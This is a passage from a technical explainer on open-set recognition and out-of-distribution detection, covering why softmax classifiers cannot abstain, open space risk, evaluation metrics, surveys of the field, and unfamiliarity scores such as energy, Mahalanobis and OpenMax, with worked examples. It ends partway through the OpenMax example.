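# Open-set recognition and "I do not know" answers in interpretable networks

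## Why a standard classifier cannot say "I do not know"

Open-set recognition is the task of sorting inputs into the classes a model learned in training while rejecting inputs that belong to none of them. It grew out of image recognition, where researchers usually train and test a model on one fixed list of classes. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) calls this the closed-set assumption. A model trained on cats and dogs, for example, works as if no other classes existed. But deployed systems constantly receive other inputs, such as selfies uploaded to a food classifier, an example from *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021). A useful system would decline to name a dish, and a better one would also give a reason that a person could check. Ordinary neural networks do neither because of their last two steps.

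### From features to probabilities

Take a network for photographs of dogs, cats and birds. Its earlier layers turn the pixels into a list of numbers called features, each of which responds to some pattern in the image. The last layer holds a weight for every pairing of a feature with a class. It multiplies features by weights and adds up the products, usually with a constant, to give one raw score per class, the logit. A function called softmax then converts the logits $z_k$ into probabilities:

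$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The network's answer is the class with the largest probability.

Suppose a photograph produces logits of 2 for dog, 0 for cat and −1 for bird. Their exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 0.37, and dividing each by their total, 8.76, gives probabilities of about (0.84, 0.11, 0.04). A second image produces logits of (−8, −10, −11). Each logit is ten lower, which suggests that the image contains few features of any class. The exponentials now total only 0.0004, but each has shrunk by the same factor of about 22,000, so the factor cancels in the division and the probabilities are again (0.84, 0.11, 0.04).

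Softmax keeps the differences between logits and discards their common level. *A Survey on Open-Set Image Recognition* (Sun and Dong, 2023) gives this as one reason why some open-set methods use the raw logits. The standard training loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, so adding ten to every logit does not change the loss, and training does not force the common level to reflect the amount of evidence.

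*Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reports the average logits of a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The largest logit averaged 9.02 on images from those classes, 7.69 on CIFAR-100, which has similar photographs of other things, and 5.51 on pictures of house numbers. The remaining logits averaged −0.12, 0.40 and 0.84 respectively. Unfamiliar images therefore had both a lower top logit and a smaller gap between it and the rest. Softmax preserves the gaps between logits, so it loses some information about unfamiliarity, but less than the worked example suggests.

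The probabilities must also sum to one, so the classifier has to divide that total among dog, cat and bird even when the photograph shows a house. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (Chen, Xiao and Fang, 2026) describes softmax confidence as a relative score. It measures which known class fits best, even if that fit is poor.

### Ambiguity and novelty

The obvious fix is for the classifier to abstain whenever its largest probability is low. This addresses ambiguity, one of two reasons to abstain that *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes. An input is ambiguous when the model cannot tell the known classes apart, as with a blurred photograph that could show a cat or a small dog. Probabilities of (0.49, 0.48, 0.03) would reveal this. The other reason is novelty, which means the input is too unlike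 the training data because nobody collected such examples, a sensor broke, or the world changed after training.

If blur has removed the distinguishing detail, more examples of the same sort will not resolve the ambiguity, whereas photographs of raccoons would make raccoons familiar. This distinction between ambiguity and unfamiliarity resembles, but does not exactly match, the common one between data uncertainty, which more data cannot reduce, and model uncertainty, which more data can reduce. Hendrickx and colleagues count errors from an overly simple model as ambiguity, while Valdenegro-Toro treats a wrongly specified model as a source of model uncertainty.

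A novel input need not look ambiguous. Bendale and Boult (2016), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, point out that a threshold on softmax rejects uncertain predictions, which is a different thing from rejecting unknown classes, and that only a small fraction of unknown inputs receive low probabilities. They also discuss "fooling" images, artificial patterns that people would never assign to the class in question. In one of their examples a real photograph scored 0.94 for its class and a fooling image scored 1.0 for the same class. (Their own remedy, OpenMax, replaces the softmax layer with one that includes an "unknown" output.)

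Ordinary photographs cause the same failure as contrived fooling images. Chen, Xiao and Fang held out half the species in a bird collection and tested a softmax threshold on them. It wrongly accepted 16% of the images of held-out species overall, but 44% of those to which the classifier had given a probability of at least 0.9. In a test on photographs of aircraft variants, they replaced an older feature extractor with a much stronger one. The share of known aircraft that the system accepted and labelled correctly rose from 10% to 50%, and the share of high-confidence unknowns that it wrongly accepted rose from 48% to 87%. The rise may not mean much, because a system with 10% accuracy is a weak point of comparison, but the 87% is harder to dismiss because it comes from the better classifier.

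### What the tasks are called

Several research communities work on refusal under different names, and the dogs, cats and birds help to keep them apart.

An open-set recognition system that has learned the class "dog" but not "raccoon" must label a photograph of a dog "dog" and a photograph of a raccoon "unknown". The usual method computes an unfamiliarity score for each input and answers "unknown" if the score is above a threshold. Otherwise, it gives the class with the largest logit. *Open Horizons* (2025) applies this method to six known classes from CIFAR-10.

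Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means determining whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data. For classifiers, Yang and colleagues treat this as essentially the same problem as open-set recognition, but tested differently. Open-set researchers usually split one dataset, for instance training on six handwritten digits and testing on all ten. OOD researchers keep the dataset whole and take unfamiliar inputs from other datasets. They also train more freely on extra examples of unfamiliar inputs, which open-set researchers generally discourage.

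Selective classification, or classification with a reject option, is the oldest of the three; Chow and Hellman were studying it in 1970. The system abstains when its label is likely to be wrong, so it is right to refuse the blurred cat even though cats are a known class. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) explains that a stricter threshold lowers the error rate among accepted inputs but raises the share of inputs refused.

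"A different distribution" can mean two kinds of shift, which *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats as independent. Semantic shift is a change in which classes occur, as with the raccoon. Covariate shift is a change in how inputs of the same classes look, as with a pencil drawing of a dog when all the training images were photographs. A drawing of a raccoon has both. The distinction matters because people usually want a classifier to recognise the drawn dog as a dog but refuse the raccoon, whether drawn or photographed. Yang and colleagues allow for exceptions such as medical imaging, where a cautious system may refuse anything that departs from its training data.

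Some unfamiliar inputs are also harder to detect than others. For a classifier of cats and dogs, a raccoon is near-OOD (out-of-distribution) because it shares their fur, ears and whiskers, while a house is far-OOD and much easier to detect.

### Open space risk

*Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, de Rezende Rocha and colleagues, 2013) gave the problem its first formal definition. It treats each input as a point in a space of features. Training examples occupy parts of that space. The rest, far from any known data, is called open space, and there is no good basis for assigning labels there. The paper focuses on the support vector machine, a classifier that separates one class from the others with a flat boundary. If that class is dogs, the classifier labels every input on the dog side of the boundary a dog, no matter how far it is from the training data, even if the input is a raccoon.

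For a single class of interest they define open space risk as a ratio of volumes:

$$R_O(f) = \frac{\int_O f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_O} f(x)\,dx}$$

The function $f(x)$ is 1 where the classifier assigns the class and 0 elsewhere. $O$ is the open space that receives the label, and $S_O$ is a large ball containing both $O$ and the training examples of the class. The ratio is the share of the region assigned to the class that lies far from any training example. For a flat boundary, it is about $1 - (r/R)^d$, where $r$ is the radius of a ball around the training data, $R$ is the radius of the large ball, and $d$ is the number of features. With only ten features and $R = 2r$, the ratio is about 0.999.

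Open-set recognition then means choosing, from a permitted family $H$ of functions, the one that minimises

$$R_O(f) + \lambda_r R_E(f)$$

where $R_E$ is the error on the training data and the constant $\lambda_r$ sets how much that error counts. Shrinking the dog region cuts open space but begins to exclude real dogs; enlarging it does the reverse. The restriction to a family does a good deal of work here. A function that accepted only exact copies of its training dogs would score perfectly on both terms and fail on the next dog. Scheirer and colleagues use a simple family: they add a second boundary parallel to the first, so that the class occupies a slab instead of half the space.

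A weakness of the definition is that it measures volume, and so treats all of open space as equally likely to matter. Scheirer and colleagues present it as one possibility among several. It also doesn't specify how to measure distance, or in which space. Bendale and Boult chose the activations of a deep network's next-to-last layer over raw pixels because they wanted a layer in which unknown, fooling and adversarial images lie far from the training examples. An adversarial image is a photograph with nearly invisible changes that make a network mislabel it, so in pixels it stays close to a training example.

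The softmax classifier does badly by this standard because it divides the entire feature space among dogs, cats and birds. A threshold on the probability does not bound the regions either. Suppose the logits (2, 0, −1) come from the weights alone, without added constants. Doubling every feature moves the point twice as far from the origin and changes the logits to (4, 0, −2), which raises the probability of dog from 0.84 to 0.98. Moving further in the same direction makes the network still more confident. Real images of unknown things often fall closer to the origin, as the lower top logits that Liang and colleagues measured would suggest, but the design does not guarantee this.

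### Networks that give reasons

Some models are interpretable by construction, which means people can read the steps that lead to the answer. This does not by itself give the models a way to answer "I do not know".

Prototype networks compare an input with learned examples. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) tested the best-known one, ProtoPNet, on bird species in *This Looks Like That* and found its accuracy comparable to that of a similar network without prototypes. Each prototype is a patch of a training image. The network measures the distance between the prototype and every patch of the new image, converts closeness into a similarity score, and adds up weighted scores for each class (*This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, 2020). *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) gives the example of a bird identified as a clay-colored sparrow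 because its head and wing bars look like those of a prototypical one. But *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) notes that ProtoPNet ends in a softmax layer, so it classifies a raccoon as some species of bird even if the raccoon resembles no prototype, and gives the closest matches as the reason. A later design, PIP-Net, can abstain when it finds no known part.

A concept bottleneck model first predicts attributes that people have named, such as "feathers", "whiskers" or "pointed ears", and then predicts the class from those attributes alone. A user can see which attributes led to "cat" and correct a wrong one. But a raccoon also has whiskers and pointed ears, and if the attributes don't include "black mask", the final step doesn't receive the feature that distinguishes it from a cat.

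Rule models state their decisions as conditions, such as "if the animal has feathers and a beak, then it is a bird." A list of rules that ends in "otherwise, dog" labels every input, and so does a decision tree, because every input reaches some leaf. A set of rules without a default can leave an input uncovered, and the model can then refuse to label it. However, loose rules bring back open space, since "heavier than eight kilograms, therefore dog" also applies to a horse.

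A classifier's answer of "cat" can be justified by showing what favoured cat over dog and bird. Justifying "I do not know" takes more, because the explanation has to show that the evidence was insufficient for every class, and whether the cause was ambiguity or novelty. Ambiguity calls for a sharper photograph, while novelty calls for a new class or a human expert.

The score used to decide whether to refuse an input may not distinguish an ambiguous input from an unfamiliar one. Artelt, Brinkrolf and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Reject Options of Learning Vector Quantization Classifiers*, studied an older kind of prototype classifier and used, among other measures, the relative similarity $(d_- - d_+)/(d_- + d_+)$. Here $d_+$ is the distance to the nearest prototype and $d_-$ is the distance to the nearest prototype of any other class. A typical dog might have distances of 1 and 9, which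 gives 0.8. An animal halfway between dog and cat, with distances of 5 and 5, gives 0. Something far from every prototype, with distances of 100 and 104, gives 0.02, nearly the same score as the animal between dog and cat.

Artelt and colleagues explain a refusal by computing the smallest change to the input that would have led the classifier to accept it, preferring changes to few features. In their example of early cancer detection, an explanation could be that some combination of blood values is very unusual compared with the training data. A companion work, *Model Agnostic Local Explanations of Reject* (2022), extends the idea to any classifier but does not test whether such explanations help people.

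### Two ways to measure refusal

Researchers mostly compare methods with two metrics, AUROC and FPR95, and both are calculated from the unfamiliarity score. In a small example, five photographs of dogs, cats and birds score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7, where higher means more unfamiliar. Five photographs of other things score 5, 6, 8, 9 and 10.

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one, so random guessing would give 50%. Two of the 25 possible pairs are in the wrong order, because the unfamiliar images that scored 5 and 6 are both below the familiar image that scored 7. The other 23 are in the right order, so AUROC is 92%.

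FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the system wrongly accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. Lower is better. With only five familiar photographs, reaching 95% means accepting all of them, including the one that scored 7. The unfamiliar images that scored 5 and 6 are then accepted too, so FPR95 is 40%. Without the familiar photograph that scored 7, AUROC would be 100% and FPR95 would be 0%. FPR95 is much more sensitive to such outliers, and AUROC can be high despite them. Valdenegro-Toro trained a network on handwritten digits and tested it on pictures of clothing. Its uncertainty scores reached an AUROC of 0.97, but some of the clothing still received very low uncertainty.

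We can use these measures to check how much softmax loses by ignoring the common level of the logits. Liang and colleagues compared the largest probability with the largest raw logit, using a standard network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. Averaged over five sets of unfamiliar images, the largest probability had an FPR95 of 49.1% and an AUROC of 84.6%, and the largest logit had 50.1% and 84.3%. With CLIP, a model that matches images to text, the largest probability did far better, with an FPR95 of 43.7% against 64.9% for the largest logit. The largest logit restores the common level but drops the comparison with the other classes, and with CLIP the comparison helped more. Neither score did well, and on the hardest of the five sets, whose classes closely resemble those of ImageNet, both wrongly accepted about three in four unfamiliar images.

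## Deciding which inputs to refuse, and what the surveys offer

Before choosing a score or a threshold, the builder of a classifier has to decide which inputs it should refuse. Suppose the classifier of dogs, cats and birds runs on a camera at an animal shelter. A raccoon walking in is a semantic shift, and every answer except a refusal is wrong. A dirty lens or a new camera with different colours causes only a covariate shift, and the classifier may well still label the dogs correctly.

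A system that refuses every unusual input also refuses some that it would have labelled correctly. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* proposes a measure that accounts for this, called outlier-aware accuracy. It counts a success when the system accepts an input and labels it correctly, or refuses an input it would have labelled incorrectly.

Suppose the classifier labels 95 of 100 clear photographs correctly and 60 of 100 blurred ones. A perfect detector of blur, with an AUROC of 100%, would refuse all the blurred photographs and no others. It would score 95 successes on the clear photographs and 40 on the blurred ones, or 67.5% overall. Accepting everything would score 95 plus 60, or 77.5%. Refusing a whole group beats accepting it only if the classifier mislabels more than half of the group. It mislabels every raccoon, so refusing raccoons always pays. (The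 break-even point of one half assumes that a lost correct answer costs as much as an error, which few hospitals would accept.)

Detecting a shift better does not always improve outlier-aware accuracy. With standard training on ImageNet, the largest logit detected artistic renditions of known classes better than the largest probability did, with an AUROC of 86.7% against 80.5%. But its outlier-aware accuracy, averaged over all thresholds, was slightly lower, at 0.658 against 0.661. This difference is too small to rank the two scores.

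Yang and colleagues leave the choice of which inputs to refuse to the application. They define a detector's task as finding inputs to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize". For instance, a program that has learned one game should refuse to act in a changed version of it. They also report that, in tests that included altered images of known classes, most earlier detectors reacted more to the change in appearance than to new classes. If the known classes included dogs but not raccoons, such a detector would refuse a drawing of a dog and might accept a raccoon.

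*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three alternatives to refusing images from a new sensor, based on the data each needs. If the shelter has labelled images from the new camera, it can retrain the classifier on them (transfer learning). If it has only unlabelled images, it can try to align the old and new data (domain adaptation). If it has no images from the new camera, it has to train the classifier in advance to handle changes in general (domain generalization). Refusing makes most sense when none of these works well enough.

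### Why a detector needs assumptions

It might seem safer to skip this decision and build a detector for every possible unknown. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that no such detector exists, extending an earlier impossibility result. In their setup, the detector learns only from examples of the known distribution. At test time a share $\alpha$ of the inputs comes from an unknown distribution, and the risk is

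$$R = (1-\alpha)R_{in} + \alpha R_{out}$$

where $R_{in}$ is the share of known inputs that the detector refuses and $R_{out}$ is the share of unknown inputs that it accepts. The training data contain no examples with which to estimate $R_{out}$.

Detection is learnable if, with enough training examples, the risk gets as close as desired to its lowest possible value with high probability. Garov and Chaudhuri use a strong version of this definition, in which the same number of examples must be enough for every pair of known and unknown distributions under consideration, and a weak version, in which the number can depend on the pair.

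If known and unknown inputs can look identical, some errors are unavoidable. But even if they never overlap, detection is not learnable in the weak version. The training set contains finitely many dogs, and the space between two of them could hold more dogs or some unknown animal. Both possibilities fit the same training data, so the detector has to treat that space the same way in either case and will be wrong in one of them.

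Detection becomes learnable under a further assumption, that every unknown input lies more than a distance $\tau$ from every possible known input. The detector can then accept whatever lies within $\tau$ of a training example and refuse the rest. It never accepts an unknown input, because none lies that close. It refuses some real dogs that are far from every training photograph, but the share it refuses shrinks towards zero as the number of photographs grows. If the known inputs also fit in a region of limited size, detection is learnable in the strong version too.

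Detection is also learnable in the weak version if known and unknown inputs do not overlap and the probability density of either group changes gradually. If the region of known inputs is also bounded, detection is learnable in the strong version. Convexity of that region, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside, is not enough by itself, but it suffices for the weak version if the known inputs also have a density, so that they do not pile up on single points or thin surfaces.

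In practice, $\tau$ is hard to set, because photographs of dogs, cats and birds do not show how close a raccoon will come to them. A value that works for houses may be far too large for raccoons. As with open space risk, the distance also depends on the choice of features. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may succeed because real data and the usual benchmarks have helpful properties, such as a clear separation between known and unknown inputs. Their impossibility proofs concern the worst case, so they do not predict how well a given detector will handle raccoons, but they do mean that a claim to detect "unknown inputs" is incomplete unless it specifies which ones.

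### Methods from both fields on the same tests

*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* shows what happens when such an assumption fails. It ran methods from each field on the other's benchmarks. It tested networks trained on CIFAR-10 on images from six other datasets, and it included four open-set tests that gave networks images from new classes.

The paper compared standard training with one specialised method from each field. ARPL+CS, from open-set recognition, learns reference points that lie far from all the known classes. Outlier Exposure, from OOD detection, adds a large set of unrelated images to the training data and trains the network to spread its probability evenly over the classes for those images.

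With the largest logit as the score, standard training reached an average AUROC of 94.4% on other datasets and 90.3% on new classes. ARPL+CS reached 95.1% and 92.3%, and Outlier Exposure reached 98.6% and 93.6%. The methods rank in the same order on both tests, and the paper reports a strong correlation between the two sets of results. This supports the view that the two fields are working on the same problem.

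One exception is Outlier Exposure combined with GradNorm, a score based on the network's gradients. It had the highest average on other datasets, 99.4%, but reached only 60.6%, not far above guessing, on new classes from TinyImageNet, a collection with more varied classes than CIFAR-10.

Images from other datasets are easier to detect partly because they can differ from the known classes even in the network's early layers, which respond mostly to edges and textures. Pictures of house numbers already looked different in those layers, while new classes from CIFAR-10 produced almost the same activations as the known ones and differed only in later layers. A detector can therefore do well on a test with another dataset by noticing a change of image style, even if it would miss a new class photographed in the old style.

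The paper then ran larger tests that separated the two shifts. For semantic shift, it used new classes of objects, birds, cars and aircraft, divided into easy and hard groups by their similarity to the known ones. For covariate shift, it used known classes with added noise, blur or weather effects, or drawn in other styles. Outlier Exposure lost its lead in these tests. On the hard group of birds, standard training reached an AUROC of 79.3%, while Outlier Exposure reached 73.8% with photographs of places as its extra images and 70.3% with YFCC15M, a collection of about 15 million varied photographs. On the hard group of ImageNet classes, standard training reached 75.1%, and Outlier Exposure reached 75.6% with the photographs of places and 72.6% with YFCC15M, so the choice of extra images determined whether the method helped slightly or made results worse.

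To find out why, the paper measured how far the extra training images lay from the unknown test images in the network's feature space. Detection was better when they were closer. In the small tests, the 300,000 extra images happened to resemble the unknown test images, and replacing them with YFCC15M made the results worse. The near-perfect scores therefore depended on that resemblance. A designer who knows which unknowns will turn up, say raccoons and foxes at the shelter, can choose extra images like them, but has less reason to expect a gain otherwise.

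### What each survey covers

Geng, Huang and Chen (2018), in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*, give the best account of how the field began. They sort classes into four kinds, after Donald Rumsfeld's remark about "known knowns":

- Known known classes have labelled training examples, like the dogs.
- Known unknown classes appear in training only as examples of what to reject, such as pictures of empty rooms.
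- Unknown known classes have no training examples but do have a description. A network could learn that a zebra is a horse with stripes without seeing one.
- Unknown unknown classes have neither, and these are the target of open-set recognition.

The vocabulary is not fully settled. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) uses "unknown known" for unlabeled inputs from known classes, such as a new photograph of a dog at test time.

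Geng and colleagues divide methods into discriminative ones, which learn boundaries between classes, and generative ones, which model the data themselves or create artificial examples. They also correct a measure called openness, which describes how much of a test consists of new classes:

$$O^* = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2\,|C_{TR}|}{|C_{TR}| + |C_{TE}|}}$$

Here $|C_{TR}|$ is the number of classes in training and $|C_{TE}|$ is the number in testing. Training on six digits and testing on all ten gives an openness of 0.13, while training on 20 classes and testing on 200 gives 0.57. The original formula of Scheirer and colleagues could turn negative under some readings. Neither version measures how similar the new classes are to the training classes, so adding four new digits or four kinds of furniture would make a test equally "open". The survey's main gap today is that it predates models such as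 CLIP.

Sun and Dong survey work up to 2023 but cover only deep networks and images, so they leave out the support vector machines used in early work. They first divide methods by whether they use the test inputs during training. Methods that do, called transductive, suit a batch of stored photographs better than a camera that needs an immediate answer. They divide the rest into discriminative, generative and causal models, and split the discriminative ones again by whether training includes any information about unknown classes.

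The survey by Yang and colleagues is the broadest guide to the terminology. It separates tasks with four questions. Is the shift semantic or covariate? Is there one known class or several? Must the system also label the known inputs? Does it receive all the data at once, or learn first and meet new inputs later? The answers give five tasks:

- Anomaly detection looks for departures from a single idea of normal, such as scratches on a factory part.
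- Novelty detection looks for new classes without having to label the old ones.
- Open-set recognition and OOD detection look for new classes and also label the old ones.
- Outlier detection searches a complete dataset for the odd items in it.

Within each task, the survey groups methods by whether they use a classifier's outputs, an estimate of the data's density, distances to known examples, or the error in reconstructing an input. It warns that density models sometimes give unfamiliar inputs a higher likelihood than familiar ones, although these models seem a natural choice. It also notes that some images labeled unknown in early benchmarks belonged to known classes, so the benchmarks penalized detectors that correctly accepted them.

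These groupings are less firm than they look in a diagram. Geng and colleagues classify OpenMax, Bendale and Boult's "unknown" output, as a discriminative deep-network method. Sun and Dong classify it as a score-based method but add that it could also count as a distance-based one, because it computes its score from distances to class averages. Yang and colleagues place it among the classifiers, with a variant that estimates density. A reader who wants every distance-based method has to look under several headings.

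The successor survey, *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024), explains how CLIP changed the task. CLIP was trained on images of so many things that "unlike the training data" is no longer a useful definition of unfamiliar. Instead, an input is unfamiliar if it belongs to none of the classes the user names. If the user names only "dog", "cat" and "bird", a raccoon is unknown, however many raccoons CLIP saw in training. At least for new classes, the user therefore decides what the system should refuse by choosing the list of names.

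Miyai and colleagues also counted papers at leading venues that used such models, up to June 2024, and found 13 on OOD detection and none on open-set recognition. They conclude that open-set recognition has merged into "hard OOD detection", which now uses its split-dataset tests. The survey sorts methods by whether they need a few images of the known classes or none. It focuses on CLIP and leaves out video.

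Tamang and colleagues cover the widest range of responses, because they include methods that adapt to a shift as well as methods that reject inputs. They argue that one model should do both, and write its goal as the sum of two separate minimisations, one for covariate-shift risk and one for semantic-shift risk. This leaves out the main difficulty, which is that lowering one risk may raise the other, as with the blurred photographs. They quote the best performance figures from the original papers without rerunning the methods, so their charts are a poor basis for choosing between methods.

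Yang and colleagues use "semantic shift" to mean a change in which labels occur, $P(Y)$, but Tamang and colleagues use it to mean a change in the relation between inputs and labels, $P(Y|X)$. The second definition would include a change in a hospital's criteria for a diagnosis, even if no new disease appears.

| Survey | Scope | Main division | Name for labelling known classes and refusing new ones |
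|---|---|---|---|
| Geng and colleagues | Open-set methods, from support vector machines to deep networks | Discriminative or generative | Open set recognition |
| Sun and Dong | Deep networks for images | Whether training uses the test inputs, then type of model | Open-set image recognition |
| Yang and colleagues | Five related detection tasks | Task, then classifier, density, distance or reconstruction | Open-set recognition or OOD detection |
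| Miyai and colleagues | The same five tasks with CLIP | Task, then no images or a few images of known classes | OOD detection, "hard" when the classes are similar |
| Tamang and colleagues | Adapting to shifts and rejecting them | Covariate or semantic shift | Handling semantic or concept shift |

The survey *Managing the unknown* (Barcina-Blanco, 2023) connects open-set recognition with uncertainty estimation and with continual learning, in which a model keeps learning after deployment. Another survey, *Category Discovery* (He, Liu and Han, 2025), reviews methods that sort unlabelled images into new groups, whereas open-set recognition would only mark them "unknown". At the shelter, such a method could group all the raccoons together so that a person could name them.

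### Explanation in the surveys

None of the main divisions in the table is based on whether a method can explain why it refused an input. Yang and colleagues list four challenges for the field and five directions for future work, which cover topics such as benchmarks and theory but not explaining refusals.

Geng and colleagues discuss a task they call generalized open set recognition, which uses descriptions of the known classes to give some information about an unknown input instead of only rejecting it. For example, a network given the descriptions "cats have whiskers" and "birds have feathers" could report that an unknown animal has whiskers and no feathers. A user would then learn what the input is like, though not necessarily why the system refused it.

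The literature on interpretable networks has the opposite gap. In *Deep Prototype Learning*, Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) reviewed the use of prototypes in medical imaging up to November 2026. They found 486 studies and analysed 101 in detail as the core of the field, of which only four explicitly detect or reject unknown inputs. The share among all 486 may be even lower, because Le and colleagues limited the core to the more original studies of classification and segmentation (outlining structures in an image) but included every eligible study of rarer tasks, three of them on open-set recognition.

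The surveys trace the problem to the assumption that every new case will resemble a stored prototype. A rare disease or an unfamiliar scanner can violate that assumption, and the model then either forces a match or reports low similarity to every class. Low similarity is not yet a sound basis for refusal, because in 98 of the 101 studies each prototype is a single point with no record of how much its class varies. The same distance could therefore be normal for one disease and highly unusual for another.

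The explanations have also had little testing. Only 26 of the core studies explain their output by pointing to parts of images or to past cases, and only four of these report results on data from a source not used in training. Four studies test whether the explanations reflect what the model actually computes.

Le and colleagues call it an open question whether interpretable prototype models can recognise unfamiliar inputs and abstain without making their explanations worse. They propose testing this by varying the scanner, hospital and disease under controlled conditions. Researchers would measure how the error rate falls as the model refuses more cases, whether its confidence matches its accuracy, and whether its explanations stay stable on the changed images.

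## Choosing a score for unfamiliarity

Once a designer has decided which inputs to refuse, the classifier needs a score that is low for dogs, cats and birds and high for raccoons. The score can come from the logits, from the features one layer earlier, or from a network trained to support refusal. Many papers instead use a high score to mean "familiar", and changing the sign converts one kind of score into the other. The designer chooses the threshold separately.

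### Softmax, logit and energy scores

Three common scores need only the logits $z_k$:

$$S_{\text{softmax}} = -\max_k p_k \qquad S_{\text{logit}} = -\max_k z_k \qquad S_{\text{energy}} = -\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

The softmax score is high when no class scores much higher than the others. The logit score is high when even the best class has a low raw score. Energy combines the evidence for all the classes, so an input with moderate support for both dog and cat looks more familiar than one with the same support for dog alone.

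The two images from the earlier softmax example, with logits of (2, 0, −1) and (−8, −10, −11), both have a softmax score of −0.84. Their logit scores are −2 and 8. The exponentials of their logits sum to 8.76 and 0.0004, and the logarithms of these sums are 2.17 and −7.83, so the energy scores are −2.17 and 7.83. The second image is far more unfamiliar according to both the logit and energy scores.

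The three scores are closely related, because $\log p_{\max} = z_{\max} + S_{\text{energy}}$. With $K$ classes, the energy and logit scores differ by at most $\log K$, which is 1.1 for three classes and 6.9 for a thousand. These two rank inputs almost identically when one class dominates, but can disagree when the probability is spread over many classes.

A softmax score fails on a fox that looks much more like a dog than like a cat or a bird. Logit and energy scores fail when the fox produces a large dog logit. Which failure matters more depends on the network. In *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition*, Van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, on some of the ImageNet classes and tested it on others. In their medium-difficulty test, the largest logit had an AUROC of 87.8%, against 80.1% for the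 largest softmax probability.

In *GHOST*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) found the opposite order with a large vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches. Their unfamiliar images came from NINCO, a collection whose makers removed pictures containing ImageNet objects. Softmax had an AUROC of 82.5%, the largest logit 78.2% and energy 73.8%.

### Distance and reconstruction scores

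Distance scores use the features $\varphi$ that feed the last layer. The Mahalanobis score measures how far $\varphi$ lies from the nearest class average $\mu_k$, in units of the usual spread:

$$S_{\text{Maha}} = \min_k\, (\varphi - \mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\varphi - \mu_k)$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how much the features vary around their class averages, and which of them vary together. Suppose two uncorrelated features describe ears and snout, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. A difference of 2 from the class average adds $(2/2)^2 = 1$ to the squared distance for the ears but $(2/0.5)^2 = 16$ for the snout. The usual version shares one $\Sigma$ among all the classes, so it misjudges distances if dogs vary much more than birds do. Dividing by very small spreads in some directions can also magnify noise.

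Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, write that this score worked well on small datasets such as CIFAR-10 but looked unstable on ImageNet until later researchers scaled the features to a common length. In Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's tests, the scaled version beat the original in 93% of comparisons on a convolutional network and 61% on a vision transformer, but it rarely ranked among the best scores on either.

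A nearest-neighbour score is the distance from $\varphi$ to the $k$-th closest training example. It requires no assumption about the shape of a class, so dogs can form several clusters. With $k = 1$ it uses the same rule as Garov and Chaudhuri's detector. The system has to store and search the training features. With a small $k$, a few mislabelled or odd training pictures can make a strange region look familiar. If the features don't capture a black mask, a raccoon's features may lie close to those of cats.

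The hybrid score NNGuide multiplies the classifier's confidence by the input's similarity to a stored sample of training examples. It led a public ImageNet ranking when Rabinowitz and colleagues chose it for comparison, but with their transformer its AUROC on NINCO was about 55%, little better than guessing.

Reconstruction scores compress an input and measure what the compression loses. One version uses principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the training features vary most. With those directions as the columns of a matrix $P$, and $\mu$ as the average of all the training features,

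$$\hat\varphi = PP^\top(\varphi - \mu) + \mu \qquad S_{\text{rec}} = \lVert \varphi - \hat\varphi \rVert$$

Suppose two features, for fur and whiskers, are always equal in training and average zero. Reconstruction then keeps only the diagonal direction. An animal with features (3, 1) breaks the pattern, so it is reconstructed as (2, 2), with an error of 1.41. An input at (10, 10) is reconstructed exactly, with an error of zero, even if it is far from every training example. Reconstruction error therefore catches new combinations of features but can miss extreme values in a familiar direction. Methods that reconstruct the image itself have a similar weakness, since a network that has learned to copy fur and eyes may also copy a raccoon well.

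### OpenMax step by step

Bendale and Boult's OpenMax works on a trained network and combines distances with logits to give "unknown" its own probability. The original version measures distances between whole lists of logits, because an image of a dog should produce a typical pattern of lower logits as well as a high dog logit.

The first step is to average the logits of the correctly classified training images in each class. For example, three dog images with logits (9, 4, 2), (8, 5, 1) and (7, 3, 3) for dog, cat and bird have a mean of (8, 4, 2).

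The second step measures how far each training dog lies from that mean. The three distances are 1, 1.41 and 1.73, though a real class would have hundreds of examples.

In the third step, OpenMax fits a curve to the largest distances only, because they show where the class runs out. Bendale and Boult used the 20 largest per class. The curve is a Weibull distribution, which statisticians use for extreme values:

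$$F(d) = 1 - e^{-((d-\tau)/\lambda)^\kappa} \quad \text{for } d > \tau$$

and zero for smaller distances. Suppose the 20 most distant dogs lie between 3 and 6.5 from the mean, and the fit gives $\tau = 3$, $\lambda = 2$ and $\kappa = 2$.

Suppose a raccoon has logits (4, 0, 0). Softmax gives dog a probability of 0.96, close to the average dog's 0.98. But the raccoon's distance from the dog mean is $\sqrt{4^2 + 4^2 + 2^2} = 6$, so $F(6) = 1 - e^{-2.25} = 0.89$.

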